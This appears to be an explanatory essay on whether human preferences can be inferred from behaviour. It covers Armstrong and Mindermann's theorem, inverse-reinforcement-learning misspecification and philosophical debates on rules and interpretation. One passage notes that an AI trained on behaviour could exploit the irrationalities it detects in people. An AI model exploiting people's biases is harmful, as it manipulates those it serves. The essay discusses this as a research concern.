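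| Explanation | Takes the doughnut at work | Asks for none at home | Both | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes doughnuts, plans well | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 6% |
| Prefers health, plans well | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 6% |
| Prefers health, short-sighted at work | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.776 | 44% |
| Likes doughnuts, plans against herself when thinking ahead | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.776 | 44% |

More evidence won't favour either of the two leading explanations. Both make it likely that Ana will join a diet club, because she is thinking ahead when she does so, and that she will accept a slice of birthday cake that someone holds out to her.

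Only a prior over planners can separate them. Suppose the observer initially gives the self-defeating explanation 1% and each of the others 33%. After watching Ana, she gives short-sightedness 77% and self-defeat 2%. The ratio between these two will stay at its initial 33 to 1 even if she watches Ana for a decade.

The general formula shows where the prior comes in:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

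To work out how well a set of desires explains Ana's behaviour, the observer needs P(p), the probability of each planner, but can't get it from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

Almost everyone will say, probably correctly, that people don't plan against themselves like this, but they didn't learn it by watching Ana. Other cases have the same structure and sound less far-fetched. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes someone who drinks coffee every morning because she can't wake up without it, but would rather not. An AI might treat the coffee as a mistake and help her drink less. It might also predict that she would behave as if she wanted heroin once she had tried it, and conclude that avoiding heroin now is a mistake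 too. Both conclusions treat her current behaviour as an error about what she really wants, and both can fit everything she has done.

### Can simplicity decide?

Scientists usually break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from general relativity, which is simpler. A physicist who believed in the angels would make equally good predictions, but with preferences the choice matters, because a machine that tries to give Ana what she wants will act very differently depending on which explanation it accepts.

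Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. Their argument starts from the simplest pair compatible with Ana's behaviour, whatever that is. A short addition to its program applies the planner to the reward function, which yields her policy. Another short addition turns the policy into one of the degenerate pairs. To build R_π, for example, the program only has to check whether an action matches the policy and output 1 or 0. If these additions take at most c bits, then

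K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

If the simplest pair were a million bits long and c were 200, the degenerate pairs would be at most 1,000,200 bits long. A sensible pair and its reversal are also close in length, since they differ by only two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the sensible pair is considerably longer than the simplest one. They argue for this but do not prove it, because a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible".

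One argument is that a sensible pair must contain information that the policy lacks. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Ana's policy specifies what she would pay after seeing each number, but not which of those prices is undistorted. A sensible pair has to specify that as well, for every product and every bias.

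People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais choices in 1974, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. A sensible account of Ana therefore includes information about whoever judges her, so the program must include it too. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one, which suggests that there may not be one.

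| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy | Proved |
| Any policy risks at least half the maximum regret | Proved by Everitt and colleagues |
| The degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| A sensible pair and its reversal are about equally simple | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
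| A sensible pair is well above the minimum complexity | Conjectured, with informal arguments |

The reversal result holds without the conjecture. Someone who finds the argument from anchoring unconvincing still can't use simplicity to decide whether Ana wants health or its opposite. If the conjecture is true, choosing by simplicity would also favour the absurd explanations over the sensible one.

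Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the problem in place. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but we could then describe Ana as indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half, and divide the complexity between planner and reward function however we liked. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's earlier version of the argument, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He took it only to suggest that the methods machine-learning researchers use to favour simple models would fail too.

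### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and in some languages the result is false. We could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible account of Ana and every other account takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, so they restrict the result to reasonable languages, where a few basic operations have short programs. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

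Even a small constant can matter, because a typical simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit. If the reversed Ana needs the two minus signs and they add 10 bits, she is about 1,000 times less likely than the healthy Ana. But which version needs the minus signs depends on the language. If "harm" is a basic term and "health" means the absence of harm, the healthy Ana may need the extra bits instead. An observer would have to know the right answer already to pick the language that gives it.

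### Should simplicity apply to the person?

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (Armstrong, 2019) quotes a reader called Veedrac, who objected that the proof compares functions when it should compare physical people such as Ana. Putting minus signs in front of two functions is easy, but it doesn't show that a person who competently pursues good outcomes is no simpler than one who pursues bad outcomes and consistently fails to bring them about.

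Armstrong replied that "Ana prefers health" is an interpretation somebody adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the world in the way her weight is. Ana is made of the same atoms under either description, so the simplicity of her body gives us no reason to choose one over the other.

The reply is persuasive if no physical feature of Ana determines which description is right. Veedrac could instead propose that Ana's preferences are whatever a particular circuit in her brain represents. A good enough scan might then distinguish a preference for health from a preference for its opposite. But he would have to explain why that circuit matters rather than another, and physics gives no reason to choose it.

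Another reader, commenting on *Is my result wrong*, compared values with files on a computer. Files are real enough and help us predict what a laptop will do, but you could simulate every particle in it without ever referring to them. With a few words changed, the proof would show that computers have no files. The reader roughly defined files as what you see when you click on the file viewer, and a person's values as what her actions serve better than most other possible actions would.

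This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the theorem that people have no values. It doesn't show that behaviour alone reveals those values, because the definition depends on the assumption that people's actions mostly promote what they want. That assumption is plausible but could mislead. In the discussion of Armstrong's earlier version, a commenter imagined that our actions, for reasons we don't yet understand, make a terrible future more likely than random actions would. An AI that relied on the definition might infer that we want that future.

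In the same discussion, a reader said that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and that this should be enough to reject the idea that he wants the opposite of what he pursues. Armstrong agreed that a few obvious assumptions like this eliminate the most absurd explanations. But a great many would remain, and he thought singling out the right one would take much more information.

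### Can't they just ask her?

Ana's colleagues can ask her what she wants, and she will probably say that she is trying to cut down. Her answer is excellent evidence for them, but the theorem still applies because what she says is also behaviour. The degenerate pairs predict her words as accurately as they predict her actions. For example, she may have a reward function on which saying "I'm trying to cut down" is what she most enjoys doing at that moment.

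The same goes for everything people have written about themselves. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, argues that an AI that had read psychology papers, Wikipedia and human fiction could still treat people as perfectly rational and their books as things they wrote for effect, as we treat a dishonest politician's speech. His example is a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than war as war is worse than peace. Before a reader treats this as evidence of what people want, she asks whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and whether he was exaggerating, and she relies on her own understanding of people to answer.

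A few labelled examples might be enough to get the AI started. If we tell it that anchoring is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational, it might work out what we mean by "preference" and then read the psychology papers as we do. Armstrong calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, biases have too little in common for a few examples to be enough. He thinks anchoring is formally very close to a preference about taste, and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias.

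Sammy Martin, commenting on that post, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Ana takes doughnuts from the box but might approve if a colleague moved it to another room. If her preferences are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. This comparison could reduce the number of assumptions an observer needs, but the observer still has to decide whether Ana is more biased when she takes the doughnut or when she approves of the move.

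### Would a brain scan help?

In Armstrong's earlier version of the theorem, the observer knows the person's brain wiring as well as her behaviour. Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a simple machine whose complete program we know. The machine presses one of two buttons repeatedly, and changes to the other whenever somebody flips a switch.

We could say that the machine wants to press the first button and that the switch forces it to do something else, like coercive brain surgery. We could also say that it wants to press the second and the switch frees it from an annoying obligation, or that it always does what it wants and the switch changes what it wants. We know everything about the machine, but we still can't tell which of these descriptions is right.

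The switch example has a real parallel in advertising. A manipulative advert may get someone to buy a product, after which the advertiser's software classifies her as someone who really likes it. As with the switch, the question is whether the advert informed her, changed her tastes or overrode them.

A commenter proposed using biology to answer this. If flipping the switch reduced the creature's evolutionary fitness, the switch damaged it, and we should infer its preferences from what it did before. That rule gives a definite answer, but it assumes that a creature wants what evolution favoured. Armstrong and Mindermann reject this assumption for humans, because human goals certainly differ from what evolution favoured.

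Knowing how a person reaches her decisions helps if we can also interpret the parts of that process. Suppose Alice's brain ran a program that estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when it was above 50%. She would look like someone who wants money. If the program instead estimated her chance from Bob's behaviour and called when it was below 50%, she would look like someone who wants Bob. But we can interpret the program this way only because a programmer gave its variables helpful names, and neurons have no such labels. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* concludes that even an agent's full algorithm would not be enough to deduce its reward function.

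One reader of that post disagreed. He thought that even aliens could learn what "wanting" means from labelled examples, at least well enough for ordinary cases, just as nobody needs a special faculty to learn what a doorknob is. Armstrong answered that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas motives are interpretations that we put on agents. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because the aliens would learn from examples labelled by a human, and those labels contain the assumptions that Armstrong says an observer needs.

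### Why people manage anyway

Armstrong's own explanation of the everyday skill, in *Is my result wrong*, is that humans have something like an empathy module, which estimates what other people want, and a prediction module, which uses those estimates to predict what they will do. Evolution tends to reuse what it has, so the modules don't vary much from person to person. Suppose two colleagues, Priya and Tom, have both watched Ana. If E stands for the empathy module, then

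E_Priya(Ana's behaviour) ≈ E_Tom(Ana's behaviour) ≈ E_Ana(Ana's own thoughts)

Priya and Tom agree because they have similar modules. Ana agrees with them because she interprets herself with a similar module, though she can also draw on her own deliberations.

If this is right, the modules supply the normative assumptions that people share, so the theorem and the everyday skill don't conflict. One of these assumptions seems to be that people make mistakes, since participants in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* did not expect others to choose perfectly. Armstrong notes that some disagreements about his result are differences of emphasis. He says that a conclusion doesn't follow without a certain assumption, and the other person replies that the assumption is obviously true.

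The explanation also weakens the argument that people must have got Ana's preferences right because they predict her so well. The two modules evolved together, so we should expect them to predict well together. An observer with no empathy could make exactly the same predictions using the reversed pair, in which Ana wants to ruin her health.

Armstrong gives little evidence that the modules are innate, and the theorem doesn't require most of their contents to be innate. It requires only that observers start with some shared assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Evolution might supply just a few, such as the assumption that people smile at what they like, and children might learn the rest. This would fit the experiment in which infants passed the broccoli test after seeing adults disagree about toys and food.

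People's mistakes about things that aren't human are better evidence that inferring preferences depends on how our minds happen to work. The habits we use to interpret people also lead us to attribute motives to the wind, the stars and the stock market. According to *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, weakening the empathy module would reduce these errors but cause more errors about people. If the module worked by pure logic, we would expect it to make fewer of these errors in the first place.

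Armstrong thinks the shared modules work well only in typical situations, and could fail for people who had radically altered their own minds, or for AIs. He uses "typical" broadly, to include seventh-century China and, even more comfortably, Star Trek, whose aliens are mostly exaggerated modern humans. On AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he describes a related problem he calls "model splintering", in which the concepts behind a goal break down, as physicists' concepts did when they gave up the ether.

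The modules are also hard to put into a machine. Tasks that people find easy are often difficult to program, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Even people who can explain a skill may struggle to automate it. Armstrong points out that chess masters did not find it easy to write chess programs.

Finally, the modules are only similar, so people and cultures will sometimes disagree, as Miller's American and Indian participants did. Evidence on how well people choose for patients and partners suggests that some of the terms the formula treats as approximately equal (≈) differ widely.

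These limits also affect software that is not usually thought of as a theory of preference. Suppose a team trains a program to detect clickbait, meaning headlines that people click on but don't really want to read. The programmers use their own judgement about what readers want, both when they collect examples and when they adjust the program until its results look right. Armstrong doesn't object to this, but he expects such a program to do badly on unfamiliar material, where the programmers' judgement never guided it.

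### The preference stance

Armstrong treats preferences as an interpretation, an idea he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several "stances" we can take towards an object to predict it (explained in Theriault and Young, 2014). In the physical stance, we use what we know about physical properties, as when we expect one billiard ball to move another. In the design stance, we rely on how a thing typically functions, so we can expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. In the intentional stance, we treat something as an agent with beliefs and desires and predict that it will do what makes sense given them. This is the practical way to predict a chess or Go program, since nobody could follow all the electrons.

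Armstrong adds a "preference stance", in which we treat something as having preferences without assuming that it pursues them rationally. He says Dennett was in a sense already doing this, because the intentional stance allows for mistaken beliefs and, in practice, a good deal of irrationality. But we take the intentional stance to predict what Ana will do, whereas we take the preference stance to find out what she wants, so that we can help her get it.

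The two feel like one activity because we use empathy for both, but the theorem shows that one can be done without the other. An AI with every video feed in the world and perfect predictions of human behaviour could still conclude that people are fully rational. Armstrong says that it would not be wrong, meaning that it would have made no factual error. But it would keep giving Ana doughnuts, so most of us would still say that it had badly misunderstood people.

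Our interpretations of people's behaviour seem simpler to us than they are. "Thor is angry" is a shorter explanation of thunder than the equations of electromagnetism, but only for someone who already knows what anger is. For a machine, we would have to describe anger from scratch, and that description would be far longer than the equations. In Armstrong's view, "Ana gave in to temptation" also seems simple only because we already know what temptation is.

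### What if the assumptions are slightly wrong?

The theorem concerns an observer who assumes nothing about the planner, but real observers and engineers make assumptions, which are never exactly right. Suppose an observer assumes that Ana plans well apart from random slips, and then sees her take a doughnut on five Fridays and make her request to the flatmate once. Each doughnut multiplies the odds that Ana likes doughnuts, rather than prefers her health, by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4. The request divides them by the same factor. The odds that she likes doughnuts end up at 7.4⁴, or about 3,000 to 1.

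After more Fridays, the observer would become even more certain. But if she had also considered the short-sighted explanation, and had found all three explanations equally plausible at first, the same evidence would have led her to give the short-sighted one a probability of 88%. She therefore can't tell from her confidence whether she chose the right set of planners.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied such errors in general in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), asking how far a person's behaviour can depart from the standard models before an observer who uses them draws false conclusions about the reward function. The answer depends on the model and the kind of error. An observer whose model includes random slips can be wrong about how often people slip and still avoid false conclusions, but none of the standard models is reliable if it is wrong about how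 steeply people discount the future. This matters for anyone observing Ana, because she seems to discount the future too steeply when a doughnut is close. In a 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate found that even very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function.

Such errors matter most if a machine acts on the result. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that an AI trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. They also point out that an AI that correctly infers where people are irrational can exploit them.

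Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan reached a more encouraging conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2023). They confirmed that someone could design a small bias that makes the inferred reward function arbitrarily wrong. But they identified conditions under which the error in the reward function grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. If Ana meets those conditions, a colleague who slightly underestimates how tempting she finds doughnuts will only slightly misjudge how much she cares about her health.

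## If people can learn the skill, must there be a rule that could be written down?

Priya and Tom agree that Ana wants to eat fewer doughnuts, but neither of them ever memorised a list of the things people can want. As children they saw a limited number of people wanting crackers, toys and attention. Now they can say what someone wants in situations they have never come across before. This suggests an argument that somebody could write down whatever they learned:

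1. People learn to apply the words "she wants X" from a finite number of examples.
2. They go on to apply the words to new cases, and they often agree.
3. So some pattern in the cases guides them.
4. So the pattern is codifiable, meaning that somebody could write it down as a finite set of explicit rules.

Hardly anyone disputes that people learn from examples and apply what they learn to new cases, even if they overestimate how well they do it. The claims that there must be a pattern behind this ability, and that the pattern could be written down, are more controversial. Philosophers have debated them mostly in relation to grammar and morality.

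### The comparison with grammar

In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed young children a drawing of an imaginary creature called a wug, and then a drawing of two. Most of the children said "wugs", although they couldn't have heard the word before. The plural ending sounds like "s" in "cats", "z" in "dogs" and "iz" in "horses", depending on the sound before it. Most adults get this right without being able to state the rule.

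Noam Chomsky made a similar point about whole sentences. English speakers recognise "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical and reject the same words in reverse order, although both are nonsense. People have finite brains but can judge any number of new sentences, so Chomsky argued that they tacitly know a finite system of rules. He thought linguists had to state the rules, because speakers can't report them and may be wrong about them.

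In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls compared our sense of justice to our sense of grammar. He wanted to find principles that, together with the facts of a case, would lead to the judgements people make after careful thought. He didn't expect these principles to be familiar maxims, and thought they might involve concepts that ordinary people never use. A psychologist might similarly write a "grammar" of wanting that yields all of Priya's and Tom's judgements, even if neither recognised it.

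This comparison shows that people can use a compact rule without knowing it, but it doesn't show that every skill has one. The plural rule is short because regular plurals depend only on the last sound of the word, and children still have to learn "mice" and "oxen" separately. *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* is more than 1,800 pages long, and linguists still argue about sentences it covers.

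Grammar also differs from preference because English speakers can hardly all be mistaken about whether a sentence is English, but Ana's colleagues could all be mistaken about what she wants. Even rules that perfectly captured their judgements might therefore not describe her preferences. Rawls noticed, relatedly, that someone who learns the principles behind her moral judgements may decide to change some of those judgements, whereas learning the rule for plurals doesn't change how she speaks.

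### Does a learnable concept need a pattern?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith offered a more general argument in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They were arguing against moral particularists, who hold that "no finite number of finite, exceptionless principles" could capture the truth about right and wrong, as Berker puts it in *Particular Reasons*. The dispute is about moral words, but the argument applies to any word people learn from examples, including "wants".

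Jackson, Pettit and Smith start from how our verdicts change as we learn more facts. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. Then we hear that she did it to save a life, and judge that she acted rightly. If we then learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first verdict. Opinions about Ana can change in the same way. If we learned that she keeps doughnuts out of the flat only because her flatmate's dog steals them and gets ill, we would go back to thinking that she simply likes them.

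Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs the rest of the argument. People can't meet every case to which a word applies, yet after enough examples they can classify new ones. The best explanation, according to Jackson and his colleagues, is that the cases have something in common and that people have learned to recognise it. Even if situations differed in only 20 yes-or-no features, there would be 1,048,576 possible combinations. A child who saw ten new ones a day would need about 287 years to see them all, so she must be generalising somehow.

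Wittgenstein gave a reason to doubt that the cases must have something in common. He argued that games share no single feature and are connected only by overlapping similarities, like members of a family. The same may be true of wanting. A baby reaching for a cracker and a commuter running for a train both make an effort. The commuter would be disappointed to miss the train, and a gardener hoping for rain would be disappointed by sunshine. The gardener has told her neighbours what she hopes for, and a patient now in a coma once told his doctors that he didn't want a ventilator. None of these features (effort, disappointment and telling people) is present in all four cases.

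Jackson and his colleagues reply that such cases still share an "either-or" feature, since each person makes an effort, or would be disappointed, or has told someone. Simply listing the cases would also give them one, since each person is the baby, the commuter, the gardener or the patient. But Tsu defends the reply because a list of features, unlike a list of cases, can apply to somebody new. The list of features is still a poor rule for wanting, because it also covers a nephew who politely says he would love more of his aunt's dry cake. We could add exceptions for politeness, sarcasm and bribes, but the list would soon be long.

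Length matters because of an objection that Tsu takes from the philosopher Jay Garfield. If people learn a word by picking up what its cases have in common, the common feature must be short and clear enough for limited minds to learn. Yet hardly anyone has produced a convincing formula even for "game". Jackson and his colleagues could answer that people pick up patterns they can't put into words, but Tsu replies that they would then have to explain how. Children learn the plural rule without being able to state it, which suggests that Garfield demands too much clarity. But this example doesn't show what form the pattern takes in harder cases.

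Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, rejected the argument from learning in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He denied that learning from examples requires the kind of similarity that only his opponents accept. Tsu also mentions a challenge based on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's prototype theory. Rosch found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. They consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance. A learner could therefore classify a new case by comparing it with typical ones, without a list of conditions. Dancy has suggested that artificial neural networks, which learn from examples, might help explain how people learn right from wrong without principles.

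These replies are good if a pattern has to be a definition. But a method that compares new cases with stored examples is a finite procedure, and so is a neural network, and someone could write down either in full. Jackson and his colleagues can also accept a point particularists often make, that the same fact can count in favour of something in one case and against it in another. Loud music might be a reason for Tom to go to a party on Saturday and to stay away on Sunday, but a rule can mention the day.

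The pattern may also be visible only to someone who knows what the things are for. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, point out that tin openers are physical objects, but there is no reason in physics to group them together. Likewise, running, saving money and signing a form may have nothing physical in common that makes them signs of wanting. This is neither mysterious nor especially moral, since tin openers are ordinary objects. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that general factors not specific to evaluation can explain why evaluative words don't correspond neatly to descriptive ones.

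### Knowing how

The argument from learning assumes that the skill is knowledge of a pattern, but the skill might be closer to knowing how to swim. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. A witty person can make good jokes without being able to give a recipe for them. Ryle also argued that knowing how can't always depend on consulting a rule. People can consult a rule well or badly, so if every skilful act required consulting one, they would need another rule for consulting the first, and so on forever.

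This objection works well against the idea that Tom consults a theory before deciding what Ana wants, but less well against the idea that his brain works according to rules. A pocket calculator's circuits carry out instructions without consulting further instructions on how to do so. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended tacit rules in a similar way, arguing that the nervous system performs the most basic steps directly.

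Dancy's own account of moral judgement resembles Ryle's. According to a review of his book *Ethics Without Principles*, he thinks a competent judge has a kind of know-how, in that they know what sort of difference a reason can make. Someone with this know-how about preferences would understand that a request to a flatmate can reveal a wish to resist temptation, without having a rule for when it does.

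Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, summed up tacit knowledge in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the turn that keeps her up follows a simple rule:

sharpness of the turn ∝ angle of lean / speed²

A cyclist going twice as fast needs a turn only a quarter as sharp for the same lean. Almost no cyclist knows this rule, and learning it wouldn't help anyone to ride. So a short rule can describe a skill exactly even though nobody follows it. It may also be that people's brains follow a procedure in every detail, but that the procedure is too long for anyone to understand.

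| Skill | Is there a finite description? | Has anyone found a short one? | Do people follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes, and they can state it |
| Forming regular English plurals | Yes | Yes | Probably, but few can state it |
| Balancing a bicycle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recognising a friend's face | Yes, if only a description of the brain | No | Unknown |
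| Judging what Ana wants | Yes, if only a description of the brain | Only for parts of it | Unknown |

A description of the brain is finite, but it is not what people usually mean by a theory. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a complete description of Tom's would include how each one affects the others. A trained neural network is easier to describe, since it consists of a list of numbers and some instructions for using them. A list of a billion numbers, printed 2,000 to a page, would fill 500,000 pages. The network might predict Tom's judgements perfectly, but somebody who read every page would not learn why he thinks Ana gave in to temptation.

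### Rules and exceptions

Suppose Tom tries to write down how he interpreted Ana's request to her flatmate. His first rule is that someone who asks others to keep a thing away from her would rather not have it. Then he remembers a boy who asked his parents to hide his birthday presents until the day. So he limits the rule to things the person doesn't expect to get later. But this excludes a woman who gives a friend her car keys at the start of a party. She expects to get them back but would rather not have them that evening. Tom sees the right answer immediately in each case, without using his rule.

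In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that no set of rules can capture an adult's moral outlook. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness. However carefully she wrote a code of kindness, she would eventually meet a case in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. This could happen without her changing her mind, because no universal formula could have captured her view in the first place. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who said that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes him as a possible "forefather" of particularism.

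McDowell thinks people resist this because they assume that acting consistently means following a rule. If no formula settles what counts as kind, then the kind person seems to be making it up as she goes along. He answers with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, but then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both of these formulas, where n is the position in the series:

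f(n) = 2n

g(n) = 2n up to n = 500, and 1,000 + 4(n − 500) after that

The teacher can explain that she meant the simpler formula, but the pupil has learned the words in her explanation from a finite number of examples too, so he could also misunderstand it. McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that pupils won't behave like this. He thinks our confidence rests on a shared sense of what is similar to what, and not on a formula that operates mechanically in the pupil's mind. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, we can't object that judgements of kindness depend on it too.

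The pupil's numbers and Ana's behaviour both fit more than one explanation. If the pupil has learned the strange formula, we will find out when he passes 1,000, but nothing Ana does will ever reveal whether she wants to ruin her health and plans against herself.

McDowell also responds to the argument from learning. It is remarkable that a pupil can handle new cases after a few examples and some talk about them. But if the pupil has a hidden formula, how he guessed it from so little teaching is no easier to explain. McDowell prefers to say that such teaching can make people sensitive to new similarities, given their common human nature and way of life.

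There could still be a hidden formula, because a learner who starts with only a few candidates doesn't have to guess wildly. In Lucas and colleagues' model, children choose between just two hypotheses about whether tastes differ, and Chomsky held that children come to language prepared in a similar way. McDowell also assumes that learners come prepared when he appeals to human nature.

He accepts that scientists might use a physiological mechanism to predict what the pupil will do, so he can accept that a finite process in the brain produces our judgements. But a description of that process wouldn't show which judgements are right. A complete description of Tom's brain would let us predict what he says about the car keys, including his mistakes, but it wouldn't show which statements are mistakes.

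McDowell's view also poses a problem for the weights Armstrong wants to attach to a person's partial preferences. In one of McDowell's examples, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. She cares about her friend but might also care about the party, so we need to know why she acted on one concern rather than the other. A general ranking of her concerns would tell us, but McDowell thinks no such ranking could cover every situation in advance. On his account, she simply sees her friend's trouble as the fact that matters here.

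McDowell gives little argument that every code must fail, and relies mainly on how implausible a successful code should seem to an unprejudiced reader. Tom's two failures make it more doubtful that a rule with five clauses would succeed, but they don't prove that one with a thousand would fail.

### Scorpions and flu vaccines

There may be short rules for inferring some wants from others, even if there is no short rule for inferring wants from behaviour. De Font-Reaulx is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He has never met the cousin, so he can't have learned this by watching how the cousin reacts to scorpions. He infers it from other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as his health.

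De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values have a "rational generative structure", in which people value many things because they lead to others. He rejects the common view in AI safety that human values are irreducibly complex. His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth to the person for its own sake. Each impact is the difference that she expects the outcome to make to something else she cares about. We can write his simplest version of it as

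Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x if o) − P(x if not o)]

His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to her, not having it is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine will reduce her risk from 20% to 8%. The impact is −10 × (0.08 − 0.20), or 1.2. If the sore arm is worth −0.5, being vaccinated is worth 0.7 overall, so she gets vaccinated. If she thought she was already immune, the impact would be 0 and she wouldn't get vaccinated.

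An observer who knows why Miriam wants the vaccine can also predict what she will think of a new nasal spray, by asking how much she would expect it to protect her. De Font-Reaulx points out that an ordinary utility function doesn't support this inference. It can represent that she values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. A program that infers rewards from behaviour might even treat being vaccinated as rewarding to her in itself.

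The formula is a step towards a compact theory, but it works only if we already know what Miriam believes and what she values for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's example of a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but can't say why he hates pain. The formula takes ultimate ends like avoiding pain as given. If people have only a few such ends, it gives a compact account of everything else they want. But De Font-Reaulx's list of things people value includes fast cars, Liverpool scoring and the preservation of the tiger, and he doesn't trace each of these to something more basic.

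The scorpion is also an easy case. Nearly everybody would hate to find one in the bedroom, so an observer could get the right answer by predicting the most common attitude. Couples who predicted each other's ratings of films and dishes did hardly better than this method would have. De Font-Reaulx's argument is stronger for a catastrophe that has never happened, since nobody has a record of people's attitudes to it. We can still predict that people would want to avoid it, because it would destroy most of what they care about. But this doesn't show that the formula could predict a close choice, such as whether somebody would rather be a lawyer or a clarinettist.

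The formula also doesn't include a method for inferring the first few values from behaviour. When we see Miriam at the clinic, we can infer that she wants to avoid the flu only if we assume she is acting sensibly to get what she wants.

### Radical interpretation

Donald Davidson and David Lewis thought this assumption was part of what it means to attribute desires to someone. They considered radical interpretation, in which an interpreter has to work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and language from scratch. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) calls the stranger Karl and lets the interpreter know every physical fact about him, including how each of his particles moves and what he would do in other circumstances. But the interpreter has no direct access to Karl's mental life or to the meanings of his words, as Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation*.

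Lewis asks how the physical facts about Karl could determine what Karl wants. He isn't offering a practical method for understanding strangers. Armstrong and Mindermann ask a similar question by imagining an observer who knows everything Ana would ever do, though Lewis's interpreter also knows what is physically happening inside Karl's head.

Lewis's answer is that we all share a general theory of persons, which consists of common-sense platitudes about how beliefs and desires relate to each other, to experience and to behaviour. The theory also defines these words. Something counts as Karl's system of beliefs and desires only if it more or less fits the platitudes. Lewis lists six principles, three of which matter most for Ana:

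- **Rationalization:** Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hopes to spell this out as maximising expected utility, and he regards decision theory as a tidy version of common sense.
- **Charity:** Karl should believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire, in the interpreter's opinion. In a passage that Lewis quotes, Davidson says that we try to find him consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".
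- **Truthfulness:** Karl should generally want to say things only when they are true, and expect the same of the people he talks to.

An interpreter who applied charity crudely would assume that Karl wants what the interpreter wants, the same mistake as the toddlers who gave crackers to an adult who wanted broccoli. Lewis therefore asks only that the interpreter's desires and Karl's could have come from roughly the same basic values, given what each believes. He also allows for differences in training. For example, Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

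The principles of rationalization and charity rule out the most absurd explanations of Ana:

| Explanation | Do her desires give her good reasons for what she does? | Could we share her basic values? |
|---|---|---|
| She wants nothing | No | No |
| She wants to do exactly what she does, whatever it is | Yes | No |
| She wants to ruin her health and plans against herself | No | No |
| She likes doughnuts at work and dislikes having them at home | Yes | Yes |
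| She wants to be healthy and gives in to temptation | Not when she takes the doughnut | Yes |

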